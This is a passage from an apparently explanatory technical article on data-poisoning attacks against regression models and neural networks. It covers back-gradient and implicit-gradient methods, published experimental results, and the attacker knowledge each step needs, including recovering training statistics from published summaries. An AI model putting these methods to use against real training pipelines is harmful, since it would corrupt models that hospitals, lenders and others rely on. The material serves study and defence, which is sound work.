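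Because a network's loss isn't convex, its gradient can also be zero at saddle points, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. Even at a minimum, the Hessian may have no inverse. For example, multiplying the bias and incoming weights of a ReLU unit, which turns negative values into zero, by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's predictions. Without a penalty on the weights, the loss is flat along that path, so the equation for how the parameters respond to the poisoning point has no unique solution.

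The size of the Hessian is a further obstacle. Inverting it takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters and memory proportional to the square. Linear regression on the house-price data has 276 parameters, so its Hessian has about 76,000 entries. Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked a network with more than 450,000 parameters, whose Hessian has over 200 billion entries and would fill about 800 gigabytes. Inverting it would take about four billion times as many operations as for the house-price model, and the attacker would have to repeat the inversion every time they moved a poisoning point.

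### Working without the full Hessian

The attacker can avoid much of this cost. The implicit gradient uses the inverse Hessian only to multiply the gradient of the clean error, so it's enough to find the vector $v$ that solves

$$\left(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}\right) v = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{W}$$

The implicit gradient is then $-\left(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\right) v$. A standard method called conjugate gradients solves such equations by starting from a guess and correcting it repeatedly. Each correction requires only the product of the Hessian and a single vector $z$, known as a Hessian-vector product. Two ordinary gradients are enough to approximate it:

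$$\left(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)\right) z \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta + hz) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta)}{h}$$

Here $h$ is a small number. In the earlier constant-prediction model, where the poisoned training responses average 0.4, the gradient of the loss is $2(b - 0.4)$. It is 0 at $b = 0.4$ and 0.02 at $b = 0.41$. Dividing the difference by 0.01 gives 2, which is the Hessian. For a network, the memory needed now grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

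Conjugate gradients is only a partial remedy. It works reliably if the loss curves upwards in every direction, as it does in ridge regression but often doesn't in a network. The attacker still has to train the model almost to an exact optimum each time a poisoning point moves, which Muñoz-González and colleagues considered too demanding for networks.

### Stepping backwards through training

Back-gradient optimisation doesn't assume that training reaches an optimum. It assumes that the victim starts from some parameters $\theta_0$ and takes $T$ steps of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$. The poisoning point is in the training data, so it influences every one of those steps. The attacker adds up these influences as follows:

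1. Train the model for $T$ steps with the poisoning point in place.
2. Compute the gradient of the clean error with respect to the final parameters, and call it $u$. Start a running total $g$ at zero.
3. Go back one training step, to parameters $\theta_t$, and add the poisoning point's influence through that step: $g \leftarrow g - \eta\left(\nabla_{x_c}\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\right)u$.
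4. Update $u$ so that it measures how the final clean error depends on the parameters before that step: $u \leftarrow u - \eta\left(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t)\right)u$.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the start of training.

The total $g$ is the back-gradient. The attacker moves the poisoning point along it, resets any value that leaves the permitted range, and trains again. Steps 3 and 4 use only matrix-vector products, so the backward pass takes time proportional to $T$.

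The general name for this technique is reverse-mode differentiation. Ordinary network training uses it to pass gradients back through the layers of a network, where it is called backpropagation. Here it passes gradients back through the steps of training.

If the network predicts a number and trains on squared error, the response of a poisoning point has a particularly simple update. With $N$ training examples, step 3 becomes

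$$g_y \leftarrow g_y + \frac{2\eta}{N}\,\nabla_\theta f(x_c, \theta_t)\cdot u$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta f(x_c, \theta_t)$ measures how much the prediction at the poisoning point depends on each weight. Changing the response therefore does the most damage when this prediction depends on the same weights as the predictions at clean points that are already wrong. In a linear model, the factor is the list of features, plus a 1 for the bias, and stays fixed throughout training. In a network, it changes with the weights, so the attacker needs to know the weights at every training step.

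### Two steps by hand

The constant-prediction model is small enough to follow through training. Its training set has 80 clean responses that average 0.3 and 20 poisoning points with response 0.8. Starting from $b_0 = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.4, gradient descent gives $b_1 = 0.32$ and $b_2 = 0.384$. Suppose the victim stops after this second step, a little short of the optimum at 0.4.

The attacker wants to know how the clean error depends on the response of one poisoning point. The gradient of the clean error at $b_2$ is $u = 2 \times (0.384 - 0.3) = 0.168$. As before, the mixed derivative is −0.02 and the Hessian is 2. Going backwards gives:

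| Training step | Added to the total $g$ | $u$ before the step |
|---|---|---|
| Second | $0.4 \times 0.02 \times 0.168 = 0.00134$ | $0.168 \times (1 - 0.4 \times 2) = 0.0336$ |
| First | $0.4 \times 0.02 \times 0.0336 = 0.00027$ | $0.0336 \times (1 - 0.4 \times 2) = 0.0067$ |

The back-gradient is 0.00161, so raising the response by 0.1 should add about 0.000161 to the clean MSE. Repeating the two training steps with the new response gives a rise of 0.000162. An attacker who put $b_2$ into the implicit formula would get a gradient of 0.00168, about 4% too high, because that formula assumes training has finished.

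The two methods are closely related. In a direction where the loss has constant curvature $c$, the implicit gradient divides by $c$. The back-gradient replaces $1/c$ with

$$\frac{1 - (1 - \eta c)^T}{c}$$

In the example this is 0.48 instead of 0.5. As $T$ grows, the two become equal if the learning rate is small enough for training to converge.

The gradients for truncated and complete training differ most where the loss is nearly flat. With a curvature of 0.01 and a learning rate of 0.1, 100 training steps produce only about a tenth of the parameter shift that complete training would. The back-gradient accounts for this correctly if the victim also stops after 100 steps. Stopping early thus limits how far a poisoning point can move the parameters, much as a ridge penalty does. If the victim trains for much longer than the attacker assumed, the attacker's gradient is wrong in the flat directions,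 where poisoning can move the parameters farthest.

### Recovering the earlier weights

The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step. The simplest solution is to store them all, which is easy for a small model but takes tens of terabytes if the parameters take up a gigabyte and training lasts tens of thousands of steps.

Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, showed how to recover earlier parameters by running training in reverse. Their method applies to gradient descent with momentum, in which each step combines the current gradient with the previous step. The latest step is stored as a velocity. Subtracting it from the current parameters gives the previous parameters, and the gradient there is enough to work out the previous velocity.

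Reversing the training steps on a real computer fails unless rounding errors are corrected. Momentum multiplies the velocity by a factor such as 0.9 at every step, and rounding the result loses a little information. Reversing a step means dividing by 0.9, which magnifies the error about a billionfold over 200 steps. Maclaurin and colleagues therefore store the digits that rounding would have lost. With a factor of 0.9, this takes a two-hundredth of the memory needed to store every step.

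They developed the method to choose learning rates and other settings, but also applied it to training data. Starting from ten blank images, one for each digit, they adjusted the pixels until a model trained on those ten images did well on real handwritten digits. A poisoner uses the same kind of gradient to change training data so that the model's error increases.

Muñoz-González and colleagues reverse plain gradient descent with a fixed learning rate, which has no velocity to subtract. To undo a step exactly, they would need the gradient at the earlier parameters, which they don't yet have. Their published algorithm uses the gradient at the later parameters instead. In the two-step example, this gives:

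| | True value | Rebuilt value |
|---|---|---|
| $b_2$ | 0.384 | 0.384 |
| $b_1$ | 0.320 | 0.371 |
| $b_0$ | 0 | 0.348 |

The error doesn't affect the back-gradient here, because the derivatives are the same at every value of $b$. In a network the derivatives depend on the weights, so the back-gradient would be wrong too. The size of its error depends on the product of the learning rate and the curvature. If the product is 0.01, the rebuilt parameters lose only about 2% of their distance from the optimum over 200 steps, but in the example the product is 0.8. Muñoz-González and colleagues say that gradient descent with a fixed step size can be traced backwards exactly, but their algorithm traces it only approximately.

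Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, describe plain gradient descent as non-reversible, so they save the parameters at a few points during training and recompute the steps in between when the backward pass reaches them. Every rerun must use the same data order and random numbers. For 1,024 training steps, it would be enough to hold roughly 64 sets of parameters at a time and run the training about three times. The resulting gradient is exact, and they have computed it for models with up to two billion parameters.

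### The first attacks on networks

Muñoz-González and colleagues first tested back-gradient attacks on spam and ransomware detection. The spam data records which of 54 words appear in each email. The ransomware data describes each program by 400 possible actions, such as changes to the file system. They trained on 100 examples, used another 400 to measure the damage during the attack, and added up to 20 poisoning points with flipped labels. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

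They attacked a small neural network with a single hidden layer of ten units, logistic regression, and Adaline. The first two were trained on cross-entropy, a loss that penalises a classifier for giving the correct class a low probability. Adaline is a linear classifier that fits class labels by squared error, so it was the only one trained on the MSE. All three were classifiers, and none predicted a quantity such as a dose or a price.

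With about 15% of the spam training set poisoned, classification error rose to as much as 30% for the two linear models and 25% for the network. On the ransomware data, the network seemed as vulnerable as the linear models. The attack computed back-gradients over 200 training steps for the network, 100 for logistic regression and 80 for Adaline.

These results showed that an attacker could poison a network without relying on an exact optimum. They didn't show the method works on large networks, since the spam network had fewer than 600 parameters and its Hessian would easily fit in memory. The training sets were also as small as those Suya and colleagues criticised in early SVM attacks.

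The larger test used a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with more than 450,000 parameters. The network had to distinguish the handwritten digits 1, 5 and 6 after training on 1,000 images. Muñoz-González and colleagues added ten poisoning points, a rate of about 1%, and made two optimisation passes over them. The attack raised the error slightly but not significantly. In the same setting, ten optimised points raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, while random label flips raised it only to 2.1%.

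Muñoz-González and colleagues suggest that deep networks may be more resilient, at least to so few poisoning points. The images the attack produced for the network looked the same as the originals, whereas those for logistic regression had visibly changed. The researchers think the shape of the network's decision function may explain this. But an optimiser that had barely moved from its starting points would also produce similar images, so the experiment doesn't show whether the network was resilient or the attack failed to find damaging points.

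### Full-sized training sets

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, repeated the back-gradient attack on the full set of handwritten digits, with all ten classes. They added three poisoning points for every 100 clean ones and compared it with an attack of their own:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss from back-gradient attack | Time | Loss from new attack | Time |
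|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 92.4% | 2.5 points | 27 hours | 2.8 points | 1.1 hours |
| Three-layer network | 98.0% | 0.4 points | 239 hours | 1.5 points | 15 hours |
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 0.1 points | 2,153 hours | 1.1 points | 75 hours |

The back-gradient attack on the convolutional network ran for about 90 days and had almost no effect. Lu and colleagues also found that larger training sets were harder to poison, even when the proportion of poisoning points stayed at 3%. This supports the suspicion that experiments on 100 or 1,000 examples overstate the danger.

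Their own attack returns to the implicit gradient, which it calculates with conjugate gradients and Hessian-vector products. It alternates one attack step with 20 steps of the victim's training, rather than fully retraining the victim's model after each attack step. Instead of adjusting the poisoning points directly, the attacker trains a second network that takes clean images with their labels and produces altered images that do more damage. This network generates thousands of poisoning points at once, so a higher poisoning rate doesn't slow the attack.

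Engstrom and colleagues point out that methods based on the implicit gradient lose their guarantee of correctness when the loss isn't convex, but Lu and colleagues' results show that these methods can still be useful. Even an inaccurate gradient helps if it tends to point towards more damage, which the attacker can check by retraining the model.

Whether the networks were resistant also depends on how one measures the damage. In percentage points, the convolutional network lost the least accuracy to the new attack. But its error rate more than doubled, from 0.9% to 2%, while logistic regression's rose by about a third, from 7.7% to 10.4%.

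Lu and colleagues then attacked networks that classify CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With the same proportion of poisoning points, accuracy fell from 69.4% to 65.2% for a small convolutional network and from 95% to 89.4% for ResNet-18, a much deeper one. Flipping labels lowered each network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Lu and colleagues did not test the back-gradient attack because it would have taken too long.

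### Stronger attacks on image classifiers

A follow-up by the same researchers, *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), first chooses a bad set of parameters, then looks for poisoning points whose gradient cancels that of the clean data at those parameters, so that training does not move away from them. The paper also derives the minimum poisoning rate needed to reach a given set of parameters.

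The constant-prediction model shows why the attacker needs a minimum number of poisoning points. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at $b = 0.5$, and the 80 clean responses average 0.3. At that value of $b$, the clean responses contribute a total gradient of $80 \times 2 \times 0.2 = 32$, which pulls the prediction down. A poisoning point exerts the strongest upward pull when its response is 1, the highest permitted, and it then contributes $2 \times (0.5 - 1) = -1$. The attacker therefore needs at least 32 poisoning points, a poisoning rate of 29%.

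When Engstrom and colleagues ran this gradient-cancelling attack on CIFAR-10, it lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. The original paper reports a larger drop, and Engstrom and colleagues attribute the difference to keeping pixel values within the normal range. The limit on values therefore matters here, as it does in linear regression.

Their own attack did much more damage, reducing accuracy from 92% to 78%. They replaced 1,000 of 40,000 training images (2.5%) and optimised both the pixels and the labels. A label could be a mixture of several classes, so it could change gradually, as a numerical response can.

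Engstrom and colleagues first had to change how the victim's network trains. With standard training, a tiny change in the data could alter the result abruptly, so the exact gradients were often infinite and of little use. Maclaurin and colleagues had seen a similar problem at high learning rates, where the gradient was correct at a single point but a poor guide to the effect of a larger change. Engstrom and colleagues found several modifications that made the outcome change more smoothly, such as averaging neighbouring values inside the network instead of taking the largest.

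A real attacker can't choose how the victim trains. When Engstrom and colleagues trained a standard version on the same poisoned data, its accuracy still fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a drop of about ten points, or roughly four times the percentage of images they had changed. At least part of the resistance that earlier studies reported was therefore due to weak attacks.

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) reports what it calls the first complete availability attack on a neural network through data poisoning, meaning one that leaves the model useless. The method starts from a harmful gradient, like one a malicious participant in shared training might submit, and looks for data points that would produce it. The attacker can keep adding points to suit the current state of the model, which the paper contrasts with earlier work where the attacker could craft them only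 once. A hospital that contributes one file of patient records has much less power than this, so the result doesn't carry over to the attacks considered here.

Some papers also use the term "availability attack" more narrowly. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) reserves it for attacks that make imperceptible changes to existing training images, usually all of them, and calls the addition of new points "indiscriminate data poisoning". People can make such changes to their published photographs to stop others from training on them. The large accuracy losses reported for these attacks come from poisoning rates near 100%, so they don't show what a small share of poisoning points can do.

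### Networks that predict numbers

All of these networks were classifiers. In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues published what they describe as the first study of optimal availability attacks on neural networks in regression. Their networks have two hidden layers, with 32 and 8 units, and one output, the predicted number. They tested the attacks on the loan data, with 88 features and 3,361 training records, and on heart-disease data, with 28 features and 1,599 records.

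The attack differentiates backwards through 90 training steps for the loan data and 100 for the heart-disease data. It adjusts the features and responses of a whole batch of poisoning points together, then fixes that batch and starts on the next. Each batch replaces 7.5% of the clean records, so six batches bring the poisoning rate to 45%. For the loan data, the attacker updates each batch 150 times and restarts the network's training before every update, so six batches take 900 short training runs for each split of the data.

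These networks are small enough that memory is not a problem. The loan network has 3,121 parameters, so storing all 90 steps takes about a megabyte. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say the experiment shows that their approach scales, but the loan network is still far smaller than the 2017 network, which has 450,000 parameters.

Without a defence, the networks had a higher test error under attack than linear regression did on the same data. The error fell as the attacker put more weight on avoiding detection, as it did for linear regression. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues plot these results without tabulating them, and suggest that the networks are more vulnerable than linear models. Muñoz-González and colleagues and Lu and colleagues concluded the opposite about classifiers.

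The poisoning rate probably explains part of the difference. The lowest rate in the regression study, 7.5%, is more than twice the rate Lu and colleagues used, and the highest leaves the clean records barely in the majority. The victim also had little protection, because the researchers set the penalty on the weights to zero after finding that tuning it on clean data gave a value too small to matter. The victim also trained with exactly the number of steps and the learning rate that the attacker had assumed.

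Classification error also doesn't measure shifts that are too small to change the predicted class. If poisoning lowers the probability that a network gives to the correct digit from 99% to 70%, the network still classifies the image correctly. In regression, any shift away from the correct value increases the squared error. Poisoning points can also distort a network in more ways than a linear model, because a network can bend its predictions up in one region and down in another, while a linear model can only tilt or shift a plane.

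Network size may also matter. In their survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note that deep networks can memorise poisoned examples without getting much worse on clean ones. The convolutional network of 2017 had about 450 parameters for every training image, which gave it ample capacity to do this. The loan network has fewer parameters than training records and trains for only 90 steps, so it can hardly memorise hundreds of poisoned loans individually, and fitting them changes its predictions for clean loans too. A much larger regression network might resist a few poisoning points as well as the image classifiers did, but none of these experiments tested one.

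## Which step of the attack needs which knowledge

In most experiments so far, the attacker knew nearly everything about the victim's training, but no single step of the attack uses all of that knowledge. Against linear regression, the attacker can use summary figures, such as averages, instead of the individual records. Against a neural network, the attacker needs the individual records and details of the training run, such as the starting weights.

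### Four kinds of knowledge

Researchers usually divide what an attacker may know into four parts, which Muñoz-González and colleagues list as follows:

- the training data
- the feature set, meaning which features the model uses and how it represents them
- the learning algorithm and the loss it minimises
- the trained parameters

A white-box attacker, or one with perfect knowledge, knows all four. An attacker with limited knowledge lacks at least one and uses a stand-in. Three of the main papers define their settings like this:

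| Setting | Training data | Feature set | Algorithm and loss | Trained parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (2017) | known | known | known | known |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (2017) | substitute | known | known | estimated |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (2017) | known | known | surrogate | estimated |
| White-box (2018) | known | known | known | known |
| Black-box (2018) | substitute | known | known | estimated |
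| Limited knowledge (2026) | known | known | known | computed from the data |

The term "black-box" can mislead because papers define it differently. The black-box attacker of Jagielski and colleagues knows the features and the algorithm, just like the 2017 attacker with surrogate data. Zhao and colleagues would call this attacker grey-box, because they reserve "black-box" for someone who can only query the model and see its predictions.

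Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe their 2026 attacker as having limited knowledge, but the attacker lacks only the knowledge of which defence the victim uses. Their results for undefended models are therefore white-box results. Jagielski and colleagues' white-box attack also took no account of the defences they later tested it against, so the two attackers had much the same knowledge, although one paper calls it limited and the other calls it white-box.

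The list also omits clean data outside the training set, which some attacks need. Some attackers, for example, measure the damage on validation examples.

### What each quantity requires

The implicit gradient combines a mixed derivative, the inverse Hessian and the gradient of the attacker's objective. The attacker also has to retrain the model after each move and keep every value within the permitted range. These steps need different knowledge:

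| Quantity or step | Linear regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Hessian | number of records, feature means and second moments, $\lambda$ | every training record, and the weights at each training step |
| Mixed derivative | the poisoning point, the number of records, the poisoned parameters | the poisoning point, and the weights at each training step |
| Attacker's objective | summaries of the clean data, the poisoned parameters | every clean record used to measure the damage, the final weights |
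| Retraining | summaries of the training data, $\lambda$ | every training record, $\lambda$, initial weights, learning rate, number of steps |
| Penalty $\lambda$ | its value, or how the victim chooses it | the same |
| Permitted range | smallest and largest allowed value of each feature and of the response | the same |

In linear regression, the Hessian is built from the second moments of the features, which are the average products of every pair of features, including each feature with itself. It contains no responses or weights, so the attacker can calculate it without knowing either. The mixed derivative contains the weights and the model's error on the poisoning point, but no clean data. Both the weights and the error come from retraining.

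A wrong guess at $\lambda$ can make the attack lower the victim's error. In the earlier example of a line through the origin, with five clean points of slope 0.5, the most damaging poisoning point against an unpenalised model was $(0.747, 1)$. Suppose the victim uses ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$. The penalty alone reduces the slope fitted to the clean points to 0.234, giving an MSE of 0.031. Adding the same poisoning point raises the slope to 0.321, closer to the true 0.5, and lowers the MSE to 0.014. An attacker who knew $\lambda$ would add the point $(1, 0)$ instead and raise the MSE to 0.046.

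A careful analyst wouldn't choose $\lambda = 1$ here, because the clean points lie exactly on a line and any penalty makes the predictions worse. Jagielski and colleagues set $\lambda$ by cross-validation, testing each value on several held-back parts of the training data. An attacker with the training data can do the same and will probably arrive at a similar value. The attacker should repeat the cross-validation with the poisoning points included, since these can change the victim's choice of $\lambda$.

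### Simulating a model that doesn't exist yet

The algorithm of Jagielski and colleagues takes as input the training data, the clean data for measuring damage, the two loss functions, the initial poisoning points and a stopping threshold. It doesn't take the trained parameters as an input, although under the white-box definition the attacker knows "even the trained parameters".

To compute the gradient, the attacker needs the parameters of the poisoned model, which the victim hasn't trained yet, so the attacker has to simulate the victim's training. For ridge regression, the simulation can be exact, because the training data and $\lambda$ determine a single best set of parameters.

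A stolen copy of the victim's current model would reveal only the clean parameters, which aren't enough. Suppose the attacker knows that the clean line has slope 0.5 but not how much data lies behind it. It could be the original five points, or ten copies of each:

| | 5 clean points | 50 clean points |
|---|---|---|
| Best position for a poisoning point with response 1 | 0.747 | 0.958 |
| Slope after the attack | 0.670 | 0.522 |
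| Clean MSE after the attack | 0.0127 | 0.0002 |

Both datasets give the same clean model, but the damage differs by a factor of about 60. An attacker who knows only the slope could still do fairly well, since placing the point at 0.747 when there are actually 50 clean points loses only about 9% of the possible damage. With one feature, an attacker who knows the slope at least knows which way to push. With hundreds of correlated features, the feature moments also determine which combinations of weights are easiest to shift, and the clean parameters don't reveal those moments.

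### Linear regression needs only summaries

To see what linear regression takes from the data, write $z_i = (x_i, 1)$ for the features of record $i$ with a 1 added for the bias. Define two totals over the clean training data:

$$A = \sum_i z_i z_i^\top, \qquad c = \sum_i z_i\, y_i$$

The matrix $A$ contains the number of records $n$, the feature means and the second moments, with the last two multiplied by $n$. The vector $c$ contains the sum of the responses and, for each feature, the sum of its products with the response. Let $A_p$ and $c_p$ be the same totals for the poisoning points, and let $I_0$ be the identity matrix with a zero in place of the entry for the bias. The ridge parameters after poisoning are

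$$\theta^\star = \left(A + A_p + \tfrac{N\lambda}{2} I_0\right)^{-1}(c + c_p)$$

and the gradient of the clean error is $\frac{2}{n}(A\theta^\star - c)$. No individual clean record appears in either formula. Jagielski and colleagues give the formula for $\theta^\star$ without a penalty in an appendix. They use it to prove that replacing every clean response with the clean model's prediction leaves the attack unchanged, because $c$ stays the same.

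An attacker who knows $A$, $c$ and $\lambda$ can therefore retrain the model, compute every gradient and optimise the poisoning points without seeing any records. To calculate the MSE, they also need the sum of the squared responses, but this only adds a constant, so it doesn't affect which points are best. If the attacker measures damage on validation data, they need the same totals for that data.

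In the line example, the attacker needs only $n = 5$, $\sum x^2 = 2.2$ and $\sum xy = 1.1$. Five copies of the point $(0.663, 0.332)$ have the same totals. Adding the poisoning point $(0.4, 1)$ to either dataset gives a slope of 0.636 and a clean MSE of 0.0081.

$A$ and $c$ are much smaller than the dataset when there are many records. The full loan dataset has 887,383 records with 89 feature columns and one response, or about 80 million values. For the attack, $A$ and $c$ reduce these to 4,185 distinct numbers, however many loans there are. Scientific papers sometimes print a table of means, standard deviations and correlations for all their variables. Together with the number of records, such a table determines $A$ and $c$ up to rounding, so keeping the records confidential doesn't prevent the attack.

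The same is true of LASSO and the elastic net. Their penalties depend only on the weights, so the data still enters the training loss only through these totals. LASSO has no closed-form solution for the weights, but a numerical solver can find them from $A$, $c$ and $\lambda$.

Clean parameters become useful once the attacker knows $A$. At the clean optimum of ridge regression,

$$c = \left(A + \tfrac{n\lambda}{2} I_0\right)\theta_0$$

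where $\theta_0$ now stands for the victim's clean ridge parameters. An attacker who knows the feature summaries, $\lambda$ and the victim's current model can therefore recover $c$ without seeing any responses. This doesn't quite work for LASSO. A weight of exactly zero is compatible with a range of feature–response products, so $c$ remains partly unknown.

Besides the totals, the attacker needs the permitted range and some realistic starting points. To repeat the victim's cross-validation exactly, they also need separate totals for each held-out part of the data. Finally, they need to know how the victim rescales the features. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues rescaled theirs using the mean and standard deviation of the clean training data. A real victim can't separate the clean data from the poisoned data, so they would have to rescale using both, and the poisoning points would change the scaling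 too. The researchers leave that effect to future work.

### Networks need the records and the training recipe

The summaries work because a linear model's prediction is a fixed list of features multiplied by the model's parameters. They fail even for logistic regression. In the Hessian that Costa and colleagues derive for it, each record has a weight of $m(1-m)$, where $m$ is the predicted probability. The weight is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 and about 0.01 for a prediction of 0.99. These weights change whenever the parameters change, so no fixed set of totals can replace the records.

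In a neural network trained on squared error, the gradient at training step $t$ is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta_t) = \frac{2}{N}\sum_i \left(f(x_i, \theta_t) - y_i\right)\nabla_\theta f(x_i, \theta_t)$$

plus the slope of any penalty. For a linear model, $\nabla_\theta f(x_i, \theta_t)$ is just $z_i$, and the sum reduces to the totals. For a network, both factors depend on the current weights in a different way for every record, so the attacker has to recompute them from the individual records at each step.

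A network is an exception if the victim keeps its earlier layers fixed and trains only the last one. That layer is then an ordinary linear model whose features are the outputs of the layer before it. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe a 2017 attack by other researchers that exploited this arrangement, though the last layer was a logistic classifier. If the last layer instead predicts a number and is trained on squared error, the summaries are again enough, provided the attacker can compute them for the fixed layers' outputs. This is plausible because many developers build on published networks.

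When the victim trains the whole network, the attacker also needs to know the initial weights, the learning rate and the number of training steps, because the back-gradient depends on them.

The initial weights matter, as a network with a single ReLU unit shows. The network predicts $f(x) = \max(0, wx)$ and is trained on the five clean points of slope 0.5, all of which have positive $x$. If $w$ starts at 0.1, training moves it towards 0.5, and adding a poisoning point at $(0.4, 1)$ makes the line too steep. If $w$ starts at −0.1, every prediction is zero and stays zero under a small change in $w$, so gradient descent never moves $w$, with or without the poisoning point, and the back-gradient is zero. Larger networks are less sensitive to the initial weights because they have many units, but different starting weights still lead to different trained models.

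In all six of Carnerero-Cano and colleagues' 2026 experiments, the attacker's simulation used the same number of steps and the same learning rate as the victim:

| Model | Data | Training steps | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Loans | 30 | 0.1 |
| Linear regression | Heart disease | 40 | 0.1 |
| Linear regression | Boston housing | 40 | 0.1 |
| Linear regression | Appliance energy | 70 | 0.2 |
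| Neural network | Loans | 90 | 0.1 |
| Neural network | Heart disease | 100 | 0.1 |

The attacker and the victim both used the full training set at every step, so the attacker didn't have to predict random batches. The linear models started with all weights at zero, and the networks started with biases of 0.01 and random weights drawn by a standard method. If the attacker draws new random weights each time they restart the simulation, the poisoning points aren't tailored to one set of initial weights, and the attacker needs to know only how the weights are drawn.

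The training recipe mattered even for linear regression here, because the victim stopped early. The attacker still wouldn't need the individual records, since each gradient descent step on a linear model uses the data only through $A$ and $c$.

None of these experiments varied the victim's recipe while keeping the attacker's fixed, so they don't show how much less damage the attack would do if the attacker guessed the recipe wrong.

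### Is this the worst case?

One objection is that real attackers rarely know this much. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) used a questionnaire to compare research assumptions with how people use AI in practice. In its sample, access to training data and models was often restricted, and it concludes that research tends to assume attackers who are too powerful. It also found that all six attack settings it examined occur in practice, so the criticism concerns the details of the assumptions more than the existence of the threat.

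Carnerero-Cano and colleagues also complain that earlier regression studies often assume unrealistic attackers, mainly because those attackers ignore the risk of detection. Their own attacker still knows the training data, the features and the model.

The assumption that the attacker has every training point remains common. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* makes it and calls the extension to partial access straightforward. The extended problem is straightforward to write down, but that doesn't tell us how much damage the attack would still do.

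The usual reply is that white-box experiments measure the worst case. Muñoz-González and colleagues concede that perfect knowledge may not represent practical cases, but say that it reveals "upper bounds on the performance degradation". Zhao and colleagues also call white-box attacks a benchmark for the worst case. Guedes-Ayala and colleagues suggest that defenders can use these attacks too, by designing strong ones in advance to test their defences. The objection doesn't apply to that use, because someone testing their own model has all the necessary knowledge.

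The worst-case argument is sound if the attacker can find the best possible attack. With the same number of points and the same permitted range, a white-box attacker can choose any set of poisoning points that a poorly informed attacker might choose. The best white-box attack therefore does at least as much damage as any other attack within those limits.

Gradient ascent can stop at a local optimum, so the measured damage is a lower bound on the worst case. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues note that the bilevel problem is strongly NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method for solving it in general.

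In Jagielski and colleagues' experiments, the white-box gradient attack was not always the most damaging. On the PDF malware data, their statistical attack did 40% better than the gradient attacks against ridge regression, even though it used only the mean and covariance of the training data and queries to the model. On the house data, the gradient attack did 78% more damage to LASSO when the attacker computed the poisoning points on substitute data instead of the victim's own. These results suggest that the white-box attack did not find the worst case, although the attacker maximises error on training or validation data and the researchers report error on test data. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore lose to a less informed attack on the test data, though a gap of 78% is probably too large to explain in this way alone.

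A successful white-box attack shows that a well-informed attacker could do at least that much damage. A failed attack, like the 2017 attack on the convolutional network, is weak evidence that the model is safe. To call a model safe, a defender needs an upper bound on the damage, such as the one Sato and colleagues calculated for learned indexes. None of the attack papers provides a useful upper bound for ridge regression with dozens of features.

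Even if we knew the exact worst case, we wouldn't know how likely an attack is. A hospital deciding how much to spend on checking its data needs to know how bad an attack could be and how many people could carry it out.

### When attackers could know enough

The white-box assumption is most plausible when the training data is public. Muñoz-González and colleagues cite public data as a case where the attacker knows the training data but perhaps not the algorithm. The warfarin records are open to scientists, and the loan and house-price datasets that Jagielski and colleagues used are available online. The attacker must also be able to add to the training data.

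Some online services let attackers contribute training data. Jagielski and colleagues note that security companies collect signs of new threats from platforms such as VirusTotal, where attackers can submit entries. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe PDFRate, an online malware detector that lets users say whether its verdict on a file was correct, so a malicious user could give false answers. Both papers concern models that their owners update with new data. The attacker can study the data from the last update before poisoning the next one, but won't know what other people will contribute in the meantime. This uncertainty may matter little for linear regression with many records, because a modest number of new records hardly changes the averages.

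An attacker might also gather this knowledge from separate sources. Suppose a website uses ridge regression to estimate the price of any house a visitor describes. A linear model with the 275 columns of the house-price data has 276 parameters, so at most 276 well-chosen queries would be enough to reproduce its predictions, if the site doesn't round them. The attacker could get approximate feature means and second moments from a public property register. With a guess at $\lambda$ and the number of records, the attacker could then estimate the feature–response products without seeing any sale prices. The register would include houses that never sold, so the estimates would contain some error.

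For networks, the attacker more often lacks the training recipe. Researchers often publish their training code, which gives the number of steps and the learning rate, and sometimes the random seed that determines the initial weights, but a company that trains privately reveals none of this. Even with the code and the seed, the attacker may not be able to reproduce the run exactly. If the victim trains on random batches, adding poisoning points changes which records are in each batch, and the result depends on where in the dataset the victim stores the new points.

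## What an attacker can do with less knowledge

An attacker who lacks the victim's records can often collect similar ones, and can guess at the learning algorithm if it is unknown. The attacker can also choose poisoning points by simple rules that need no gradient. Against linear regression, these substitutes often weaken the attack surprisingly little.

### Substitute training data

Jagielski and colleagues computed poisoning points on a substitute dataset and added them to the victim's training set. The attacker still knew the features and the learning algorithm. The table gives the victim's MSE after this transferred attack, divided by its MSE after the same attack computed on the victim's own data. A ratio of 1 means using substitute data made no difference.

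| Data | Gradient attack, ridge | Gradient attack, LASSO | Statistical attack, ridge | Statistical attack, LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin | 1.30 | 1.09 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Loans | 1.10 | 1.03 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Houses | 0.48 | 1.78 | 0.89 | 1.03 |

On the warfarin and loan data, the transferred gradient attack did slightly more damage than the original in all four cases. (The paper's text mentions a 3% drop for LASSO, but the table shows a rise of that size.)

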